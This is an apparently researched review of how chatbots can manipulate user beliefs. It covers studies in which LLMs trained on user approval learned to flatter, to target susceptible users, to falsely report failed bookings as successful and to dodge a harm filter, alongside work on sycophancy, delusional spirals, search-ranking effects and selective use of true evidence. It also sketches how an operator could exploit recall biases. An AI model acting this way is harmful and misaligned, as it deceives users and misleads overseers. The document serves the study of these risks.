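A system that maximises approval for a single reply will be accurate with the unsure user. Over three replies, however, accuracy gets an average of 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.1 thumbs-up, and flattery gets 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.4. The first flattering reply gets less approval than an accurate one but makes the user easier to please. The system can learn to flatter just by trying both kinds of reply and repeating the sequences that got more approval, without any aim of changing beliefs.

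A system that looked only one reply ahead would have no incentive to convince the unsure user, but it would still flatter anyone who was already convinced. Carroll and colleagues add that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people. They also consider judging every step by the person's initial preferences. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the system will keep feeding them to him and may prevent him from changing his mind.

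"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compared eight definitions of good behaviour towards people whose preferences change, and all of them either allowed undesirable influence or were so cautious that the system would often do nothing. Part of the difficulty is that the same mathematics can describe a good influence. A reluctant pupil whose teacher makes them love music could show the same early disapproval and later approval as Bob. The formula shows when a system has an incentive to change someone, but people still have to decide which changes are acceptable.

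### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such incentives produce manipulation in practice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies good or bad. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the others.

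Some simulated users asked for support with a harmful habit and rewarded encouragement. Others asked about politics and rewarded agreement. A third group asked the chatbot to book a ticket. The booking tool failed, which these users did not see, and they tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar problems.

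In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this minority and continued to give the others appropriate advice.

The business-plan example shows how flattering only some users can raise approval. Suppose 98% of users respond like the unsure user and 2% like the convinced one, and that nobody's beliefs change. A chatbot that is always accurate earns approval 69.4% of the time, one that always flatters earns it 60.6% of the time, and one that flatters only the convinced users earns it 70.4% of the time. Targeted flattery gains only one percentage point over constant accuracy, but it doesn't reduce approval among the other users, so training for approval would not discourage it. A developer who looked only at average ratings would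 see a slight improvement.

Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot a considerable hint by including background descriptions that portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent. They report that the chatbot also learned to target susceptible users without the description of gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. Real conversations probably contain many such differences, though they might be harder for a chatbot to detect.

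The attempted fixes only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Without these examples, the tests often failed to detect a change, and they detected none when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible.

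The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and began talking users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The study shows what happens when a model is trained on exploitable feedback, but not how many people would give such feedback, because the researchers instructed the simulated users how to react. They acknowledge that one setting, in which users asked whether to try something harmful and then had a good experience, was unrealistic. They also trained over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. Most of the manipulation they found therefore came from pursuing approval within one or two replies, rather than from the longer strategy in Carroll and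 colleagues' example.

### What developers have found since

Later evidence from working products confirms part of this account. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report by the developers of a chatbot meant to be engaging, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. The developers found that these predictions did not work well as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot tends to thank them or wish them good night. The models came to give flattery high scores, although the polite goodbyes merely accompanied users' satisfaction and did not cause it. The developers compare this with a sycophancy problem that OpenAI had identified in ChatGPT. The models also gave long answers higher scores than clarifying questions, because users seldom rated the questions and instead waited for the final answer. The developers now use the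 predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues that user feedback reflects people's real preferences and so is harder to exploit than a reward model's estimate of them. In live tests, training on user feedback increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. These results show that the method works on real people at scale, but watch time does not measure whether the system changed what people wanted. Carroll and colleagues object that appealing to "real preferences" does not settle which preferences should count when a person's preferences change.

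Chatbot developers also rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and a preference model learns to predict which they will choose. Training then rewards the chatbot for replies that the preference model rates highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after such training, but notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination was responsible. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), the people who compare replies tend to perceive agreement as quality, and the preference model learns this from their choices. The paper concludes that no amount of preference data can eliminate the problem. That seems too strong, since developers can ask people to compare replies for accuracy, and at least one preference model did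 not clearly favour harmful agreement.

### How sycophancy affects users

Sycophancy counts as exploitation only if it affects the user's judgement as well as pleasing them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this with people who discussed interpersonal conflicts with an AI model. Those who received sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict than those who received non-sycophantic replies. They also rated the replies higher, trusted the model more, and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer who measured only satisfaction would therefore have preferred the version that made people less willing to repair their conflicts.

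Agreement may not be the only reason for the effect. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. Users may have judged themselves more favourably partly because the replies drew less attention to the other person. This explanation is tentative because it rests on an exploratory analysis of the replies.

People can also become more confident without learning anything. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. One version gave feedback that confirmed the person's current guess, another gave feedback that could disprove it, and a third was a GPT model without special instructions. Confirming feedback raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the rule. Because the task had a known answer,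 researchers could tell whether people's confidence was justified, which is much harder in a quarrel between friends. But people have little attachment to a guess about a rule, and might react differently to feedback about their politics or their marriage.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites related work by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), whose title, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, summarises the result. Together, these studies support the claim that agreement can strengthen views people already hold. But they measured fairly short interactions, whereas the most alarming reports concern people who talked to a chatbot for weeks.

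### Belief spirals

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite his case and the Human Line Project's count of almost 300 others. They test whether such a spiral requires poor reasoning by simulating a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

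The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each round, she says whether she thinks the claim is true, choosing her answer at random with probabilities that match her current beliefs. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent evidence to do so.

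The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she gives every report a likelihood ratio of (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5. A surplus of 12 reports in favour of the false answer gives odds of 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130 to 1, which is more than 99% confidence. As she becomes more confident in the false answer, she states it more often, and the sycophantic chatbot then supplies more evidence for it.

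Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that invented evidence at random did less damage because its errors did not follow the user's opinions, so the feedback between opinion and reply adds to the harm of false statements.

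The researchers then prevented the chatbot from inventing anything. The spirals became rarer but did not disappear, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. When the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it, which has a probability of 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. The user is misled by true reports because they treat selected evidence as a random sample.

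Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but only partly. The informed user estimated the level of sycophancy from the replies and discounted them accordingly. She was still misled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, while higher levels were easier for her to detect. She did worse with the truthful sycophant than with the one that invented evidence, probably because selective use of true evidence is harder to detect.

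Chandra and colleagues regard the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but this holds only within their model, where the chatbot is the user's only source of information. A person who asks a doctor or reads a newspaper can escape the spiral, and a less than ideal reasoner might stop listening to the chatbot. The researchers also chose the strength of the evidence and the number of rounds arbitrarily, though they say that other values give the same general pattern. The simulation shows that a spiral can occur without irrationality, but not that this is what happened to Torres or how common such spirals are.

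### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for these patterns in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied what they call disempowerment, which occurs when someone's beliefs become inaccurate, or when their value judgements or actions depart from their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

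The researchers called the potential for false beliefs "reality distortion potential" and defined its levels as none, mild, moderate and severe. It was mild if Claude was sycophantic or left a small factual error uncorrected, moderate if it validated questionable beliefs or gave biased information, and severe if it confirmed delusions or fabricated information. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and a more capable one rated the rest, so the researchers did not have to read the conversations.

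They found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

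In 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some users said that Claude had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because people may act on a false belief without returning to mention it.

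Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically, a user sought confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user then made a more elaborate claim based on it. Most of these conversations escalated. This resembles the loop in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, although the user there did not seek agreement.

The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received a much lower share than average, often because the users said they regretted what they had done. Approval is a particularly poor safeguard against false beliefs, because people who hold a false belief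 do not recognise it as false.

Training directly on these ratings would presumably encourage the behaviour. The researchers therefore tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This counts against the view that preference training must make sycophancy worse, but the preference model did not solve the problem either. The program that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

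The rates are rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so Claude could still often have confused moderate with severe. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and each of their ratings applied to a whole conversation. Among the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the mix of people giving ratings had changed. Other companies' chatbots may have quite different rates.

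### Confirming a belief and implanting one

A chatbot confirms a belief when it strengthens something the user already thinks, and implants a belief when it introduces one the user would not otherwise have thought of. Most of the evidence about sycophancy concerns confirmation. Cheng and colleagues' participants already had their own side of a conflict, and the users in Anthropic's data mostly sought validation for their own claims.

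*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses "belief offloading" for cases in which people leave the work of forming and maintaining their beliefs to an AI system. This is closer to implanting beliefs, and it need not involve flattery, since a person can adopt a false belief by asking a chatbot a question and trusting the answer.

Clinical reports include both kinds. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, describe a 26-year-old woman who, after two nearly sleepless nights with a chatbot, came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative. The chatbot assured her that she was not crazy. She had a history of depression and anxiety and was taking stimulants. They also describe a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide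 after a chatbot gave him false medical information. The resulting bromide poisoning caused his paranoia and hallucinations.

The review proposes, as a hypothesis, a "delusional feedback loop" in which a vulnerable person talks to a chatbot, receives validation, and returns for more. It says the causes remain unclear. In one place it describes its 35 sources as "35 clinical cases", but they are weaker evidence than that suggests because they include opinion articles and a survey of media reports as well as descriptions of patients. One of the larger clinical sources covers 38 psychiatric patients whose records linked chatbot use to worsening symptoms, but people who are becoming ill may also turn to chatbots more often.

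*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that specific, adjustable behaviours of AI systems could shift people's beliefs. It notes that clinicians have begun to describe delusions associated with long chatbot conversations, and that many more users report milder changes in conviction. The paper's suggestion is also a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by changing a single behaviour, such as how readily a chatbot agrees, and measuring users' beliefs before and after.

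Osler (2026), at the University of Exeter, starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend across people and the tools they use. According to Deccan Herald, Osler argues that people may come to share delusions with a chatbot because it combines the authority of a technology with the apparent empathy of a companion. Osler reached these conclusions, which the newspaper calls "findings", through a philosophical argument about existing cases, and did not measure how often or how strongly chatbots change beliefs.

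The article describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks describing his plans to an AI companion, which affirmed his belief that he was well trained to carry them out. Nobody can tell from the conversations whether he would have gone ahead without that affirmation.

A chatbot can create a belief just by agreeing with a user. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user begins with no view either way and states her first opinion at random. If the chatbot then agrees often enough, she can become almost certain of that opinion, which she would probably not hold without the chatbot. An operator who wanted to spread a particular belief could make a chatbot agree more readily with users who happened to voice it.

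Researchers would have to record what users believed before the conversation and randomly assign some of them to a less agreeable chatbot to separate the two in real people. Anthropic's data don't allow this because each transcript begins when the user starts typing.

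## Shifting belief by selecting what comes to mind

A person can reach a false conclusion from true statements if someone else chooses which ones they hear. The truthful sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' simulation misled an ideal reasoner this way. The availability heuristic makes real people even more vulnerable, because some true examples are much easier to recall than others.

### How recall becomes an estimate

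Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023), in *Memory and Probability*, turned the availability heuristic into a mathematical model. In the model, a person has a store of experiences, including things they have heard from others or seen in the news. To compare two possibilities, they think about each in turn, recall a sample of experiences, and count the ones that fit. If R₁ is the number of examples they recall for the first possibility and R₂ the number for the second, their estimate of the first is

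R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

The model assumes that people tend to recall experiences similar to whatever they are thinking about. When someone thinks about a possibility H, the probability that they recall a particular experience e is

S(e, H) / (the sum of S(u, H) over all experiences u),

where S measures similarity. Dividing by the sum means that experiences compete with one another. Someone trying to think of deaths in floods may instead remember an accidental drowning, or a person who survived a flood. Psychologists call this interference, and it makes a possibility seem less likely because fewer examples of it come to mind.

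Similarity is not the only thing that affects recall. Bordalo and colleagues note that extreme or surprising experiences may also be more memorable, though they leave this out of their main model. Suppose someone remembers 100 operations that friends or newspapers have described, and 20 of them went wrong. If all 100 are equally easy to recall, failures will seem to make up 20% of operations. If vivid stories make each failure four times as easy to recall, the 20 failures weigh as much as 80 ordinary memories, and the felt share is

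80 / (80 + 80) = 50%.

Every story was true. More generally, if p is the real share of an outcome and each example of it is k times as easy to recall as an example of any other outcome, the felt share is kp / (kp + 1 − p). This multiplies the odds by k, exactly as evidence with a likelihood ratio of k would, although the person has learned nothing new about how often operations fail.

Someone who controls what the person hears can also add memories. If a chatbot tells this person about 20 more real failures, just as vivid, and no successes, the felt share of failures rises to 160 / (160 + 80), or 67%.

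### Testing the model with lists of words

Bordalo and colleagues tested their model on students at Bocconi University in Milan, with about 240 in each group. The students saw 40 words one at a time, without knowing what the researchers would ask. They then estimated the chance that a word picked at random from the list was an animal, and afterwards listed the words they remembered. They could earn a bonus for accuracy.

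| Words on the list | Alternative in the question | Average estimate for animals | Animals among recalled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% animals, 80% people's names | "anything else" | 22.5% | 40% |
| 40% animals, 60% people's names | "anything else" | 41% | 54% |
| 40% animals, 60% unrelated words | "anything else" | 52.7% | 66% |
| 40% animals, 60% people's names | men's names and women's names | 38.9% | 50% |

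Students made the largest error when the words that were not animals were unrelated words such as "sled", "pure" and "half". They overestimated the share of animals by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 1 point when the other words were names.

In the model, this happens because of interference. Suppose a student thinking about animals finds each animal five times as easy to recall as any other word. If the list has 40 animals and 60 other words, the student recalls an animal 200 / (200 + 60), or 77%, of the time. If the other words are all names, thinking about names works equally well, and the student recalls a name 300 / (300 + 40), or 88%, of the time. The student's estimate of the share of animals is then 77 / (77 + 88), or 47%. If the other words are miscellaneous, the student has only "anything else" as a prompt, which works poorly. If it makes each of those words only 1.25 times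 as easy to recall as an animal, the student recalls one of them 75 / (75 + 40), or 65%, of the time, and the estimate for animals rises to 54%. These figures for ease of recall are invented, but they show how the estimate can change while the real share stays at 40%.

People tend to overestimate the likelihood of a danger that takes one easily pictured form, such as a plane crash, when the alternative is a mix of unrelated outcomes. An operator could use this without exaggerating anything.

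Students who recalled relatively more animals also gave higher estimates, as the model predicts. The recalled words may not have caused the estimates, since both could depend on how easily animals came to mind. The estimates were much more accurate than the lists. In the first group, animals made up 40% of the recalled words, but the students' average estimate was 22.5%. They apparently had some sense of the real proportion besides the examples they could name, so the jump from 20% to 50% in the example about operations may be larger than it would be in practice.

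### Framing the question

The last group in the table saw the same mixture of words as the second group, but the question listed men's names and women's names instead of "anything else". This change in the question alone lowered the average estimate for animals by 2.1 points, which is a small effect.

Bordalo and colleagues cite larger effects of this kind from earlier research. People judge death from "natural causes" less likely than death from "cancer, heart attack, or other natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming cancer and heart attacks brings to mind examples that the general phrase does not. But added detail can also lower estimates. People judge death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "any disease", perhaps because unusual examples draw attention away from common ones.

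The model may also explain why people pay too much to insure against a specific danger but save too little for the many expenses nobody has described to them. A chatbot that sells insurance could describe one real danger in detail and group the rest under "other risks". The customer would then probably overestimate that danger and neglect the others.

### Anchors and first impressions

Selective recall could also explain some anchoring. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people asked whether African countries made up more or less than 65% of UN members may have thought of reasons why the share might be high, while people asked about 10% may have thought of reasons why it might be low. Each group would then have based its estimate on a biased sample of its own knowledge. Selective recall is a weaker explanation for the students who had five seconds to multiply eight numbers, because they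 were calculating rather than recalling examples. Bordalo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and designed their experiments to avoid anchoring people to particular numbers.

The evidence for order effects in recall is more direct. Bordalo and colleagues found that students were more likely to recall words that had appeared early. In the model, an early item has a higher k. A chatbot could therefore give two people the same facts but leave them with different impressions by changing which facts came first.

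The order of items on a computer screen also affects whether people read them at all. A 2015 paper by the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reprinted in Epstein's written testimony to a US Senate committee (Epstein, 2023), cites an analysis of about 300 million clicks on a search engine. The first result received 32.5% of the clicks, the second received 17.6%, and all results beyond the first page together received 8.5%. People may never read an item near the bottom of a long list, and so have no memory of it.

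### The search-ranking experiments

Epstein and Robertson tested whether the order of search results could change how people would vote. They built a mock search engine with 30 real results about the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott competed to be prime minister. They chose this election because American participants would know little about it. Participants read short biographies of both candidates, said how they would vote, searched for up to 15 minutes, and said again how they would vote.

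All participants had access to the same 30 pages. For one group, the results began with the pages most favourable to Gillard and ended with those most favourable to Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate.

The researchers measured the effect with what they call "vote manipulation power". If x people support the favoured candidate before the search and x′ do so afterwards, it is

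(x′ − x) / x.

In three small experiments in San Diego, each with 102 people, support for the favoured candidates rose by 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7%. In the first, it rose from 31 to 46 out of 68 people, but 14 of the 15 additional votes went to Gillard. A larger online experiment, with 2,100 people from all 50 US states, is more informative.

| Order of results (700 people each) | Gillard voters before | Gillard voters after |
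|---|---|---|
| Favoured Gillard | 317 | 489 |
| Favoured Abbott | 316 | 228 |
| Favoured neither | 333 | 377 |

Among the 1,400 people in the two biased groups, the number who supported the favoured candidate rose from 701 to 961. The number of supporters therefore increased by 37.1%, while their share of the groups rose by 18.6 percentage points, from 50.1% to 68.6%. The 37.1% figure is not the share of voters whom the rankings converted. This measure also makes a change look larger when the candidate starts with little support. In a group of 100, a rise from 10 to 20 supporters counts as 100%, but a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 20%.

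The effect is large even when measured in percentage points. In this experiment, the researchers had disguised the bias by moving one result that favoured the other candidate up to third place, and 91.4% of participants showed no sign of noticing it. Participants counted as aware only if they said that something about the rankings bothered them and then mentioned bias in their own words, so some may have suspected it without saying so. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among those who noticed and 36.3% among those who didn't. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness strengthened the effect, but only 120 people noticed the bias and the margins of error overlap, so the evidence for this is weak.

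Real voters know more about the candidates. During India's 2014 national election, the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,150 undecided voters and three candidates, and support for the favoured candidate rose by 10.6%. Each of the three groups saw results that favoured a different candidate, so about a third of participants would have supported their group's favoured candidate at the start, and a 10.6% rise from there is only about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers also report a rise of 19.8% after leaving out 56 people with "oppositional responses". Leaving out people because they responded the wrong way would raise the figure in almost any experiment, so 10.6% is the better estimate.

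### Replications and doubts

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment as part of a project with 3,600 people in 39 countries, and found an increase of 39.0%. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) extended the method to opinions about AI, fracking and the origins of homosexuality. They tested 1,137 Americans who had said they held no strong views on the topic, and found increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. In the AI experiment, the number who chose the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, or by 12.6 percentage points. The researchers did not disguise the bias in that experiment, and 38.2% of people in the biased groups noticed it.

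These results suggest that the effect is repeatable, although Epstein was an author of both papers. They do not show why it happens. One explanation, in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, is that people learn to trust high-ranking results because most searches are for simple facts and the correct answer usually comes first, and that they then extend this trust to questions of opinion. On this account, a high rank is a cue, like a familiar name in a newspaper.

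Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, proposed a simpler explanation. Epstein and Robertson's rankings filled the first page almost entirely with results that favoured one side, so people who read only that page would have seen more arguments for that side, whether or not they gave extra weight to the top result. To separate the two explanations, Draws and colleagues showed people with mild opinions a single page of ten results, half for and half against, and varied only how strongly the order favoured one side. They used five topics, including whether zoos should exist, and registered their predictions in advance.

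The order of the results made no detectable difference to how far people changed their minds. An unplanned analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they examined. In terms of Bordalo and colleagues' model, the ranking seems to matter mainly because it affects which examples enter memory, and less because it makes some easier to recall.

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* fits this explanation. In a standard version of Epstein and Robertson's experiment, people opened an average of only 4.25 search results, and support for the favoured candidate rose by 44.1%. Their average impression of that candidate fell slightly, from 7.10 to 6.90, but their impression of the other candidate fell from 7.07 to 4.42, presumably because they had read mostly unfavourable things about the other candidate. Adding a box with a direct answer above the results reduced the average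 number opened to 3.35, but the increase in support, 48.7%, was not significantly different.

*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) raises a further doubt. It studied people who made several searches on a debated topic and found that the level of bias in the results did not affect how their attitudes changed. People who search repeatedly may see more opposing views, so experiments with a single list of results could exaggerate the effect of a biased ranking.

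### Selection by search terms

People also bias their own search results without help from an operator. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies covering Google, ChatGPT and an AI version of Bing, among other systems. People's existing beliefs influenced the search terms they chose, and the systems returned narrow results that fit those terms. This combination can limit how much people change their minds.

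This resembles recall in Bordalo and colleagues' model, where thinking about a possibility brings similar experiences to mind. Someone who suspects that coffee is harmful will tend to remember examples of harm, and may then search for "dangers of coffee" and find more. Because the suspicion influenced both what they remembered and what they searched for, the results are not independent confirmation, even though they seem to be.

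A chatbot can combine selected information with flattery. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* describes a preregistered experiment in which people used AI-supported search to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. The researchers varied whether the information favoured or opposed the system, and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were somewhat less affected, as people familiar with the candidates seem to have been in India.

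### Slanted summaries that contain no errors

A chatbot can influence opinion even when nobody asks it to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two historical events. These were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, which involved 65,000 workers, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments.

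The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, they told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. All the AI summaries were accurate. After reading each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

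| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | n/a |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. For the liberal summary, the figure is about 58%.

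The default summary, for which the researchers had not requested any slant, moved readers about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. They also found that GPT-4o tended to write liberal summaries of a wide range of similar events, even when they did not tell it to write as a historian. This slant may be unintended, because models can acquire political leanings at several stages of training.

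The evidence that the default summary changed opinions is weaker than the evidence that the liberal one did. When Shu and colleagues divided participants by ideology, the default summary had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further test found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The liberal summary moved all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative one significantly moved only conservatives. The study also covered only two events and one model, and measured responses only immediately after people read the text. It measured opinions about strikes and teaching rather than beliefs about what had happened. AlphaGalileo's press release, *AI's hidden bias*, includes a comment that the effects are modest but could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test repeated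 use.

### What behavioural data would add

These experiments used fairly simple methods to select material. Epstein and Robertson asked three independent people to rate web pages, and Shu and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose what to emphasise. Neither team trained a model to identify which examples readers would remember.

An operator with behavioural data could try to estimate this. The time someone spends on a story roughly indicates whether it held their attention. If they mention it a week later, they evidently still remember it, and if they pass it on to a friend, they rehearse it and put it into the friend's memory too. In the example about operations, such records would help the operator estimate k for each true story. The operator could then present the same number of stories on each side of a question, but choose those with the highest k for one side and those with the lowest k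 for the other. The first side's stories would be much easier to recall.

Bordalo and colleagues had to ask their students to list what they remembered. A chatbot with a long record of conversations can observe something similar without asking, because people bring up examples when they explain their opinions. These signals are imperfect, since someone may spend a long time on a story because it is badly written, or share it because they find it ridiculous. A learner model could partly correct for this by predicting what a person will say later instead of how long they will look at a story, but the operator would still have to check whether the person's estimate had changed.

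### Why checking each sentence is not enough

Fact-checkers normally check whether individual statements are true. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, this method could not have distinguished a biased ranking from a neutral one, because all the groups had access to the same pages. Similarly, checking GPT-4o's summaries for factual errors would have passed both the liberal and the conservative versions.

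The missing information is how the statements were chosen. Suppose a product has thousands of reviews, and a customer wants to know whether 20% or 50% of them are complaints. A chatbot quotes ten genuine reviews, all of them complaints. If it picked the reviews at random, this result would be (0.5 / 0.2)¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as likely if half the reviews were complaints, and the customer could be almost certain that half were. But a chatbot that looks for complaints can find ten in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the customer should not change their mind. Checking that the reviews are genuine does not show the customer how the chatbot picked them.

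A checker would have to compare the ten reviews with the thousands that the chatbot left out. This is possible for reviews but much harder for a summary of a 1919 strike, because historians have no agreed list of facts that a fair summary should draw on. Shu and colleagues could measure only how opinions differed from those of people who had read Wikipedia, whose editors had also chosen what to include.

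## Repeated claims and the feeling of truth

A chatbot can make a claim more believable by repeating it, even without offering any evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it for almost fifty years.

### The standard experiment

In 1977, Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge a list of true and false statements, including the false claim that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, the same people judged new lists that repeated some of the statements. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not the statements were true, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of how repetition affects opinions.

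Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, often while doing something unrelated, such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus that of the new ones. Unlike people with a false memory, these participants are right that they have seen the statement before, but they mistakenly treat that as a reason to believe it.

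### Why repetition feels like evidence

The most common explanation for why repeated claims feel true is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes in a statement. People read a statement faster the second time, and they take the ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that ease can have good causes, such as a coherent argument, and irrelevant ones, such as repetition or a more readable colour contrast. People notice the ease more readily than its cause. The study's title suggests that repetition can increase belief in a claim even when it conflicts with a person's general view of the subject.

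A second explanation, the referential theory, is that reading a statement activates the concepts in it and strengthens the links between them in memory, so the statement seems more coherent next time. This theory is compatible with the fluency explanation, since coherent statements are also easier to process. A third explanation, from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, is that people at first believe whatever they understand and need further effort to reject it.

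These explanations differ over whether repetition changes what people believe or only how a statement feels when they see it again. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) tested this with statements that contradicted earlier ones. Some participants read the false claim that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Later, they judged the truth of a true statement, that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. If the false claim had only made its subject feel familiar, participants should have found the Columbia statement more believable, or no different. If they had come to believe the false claim, they should have found the Columbia statement less believable.

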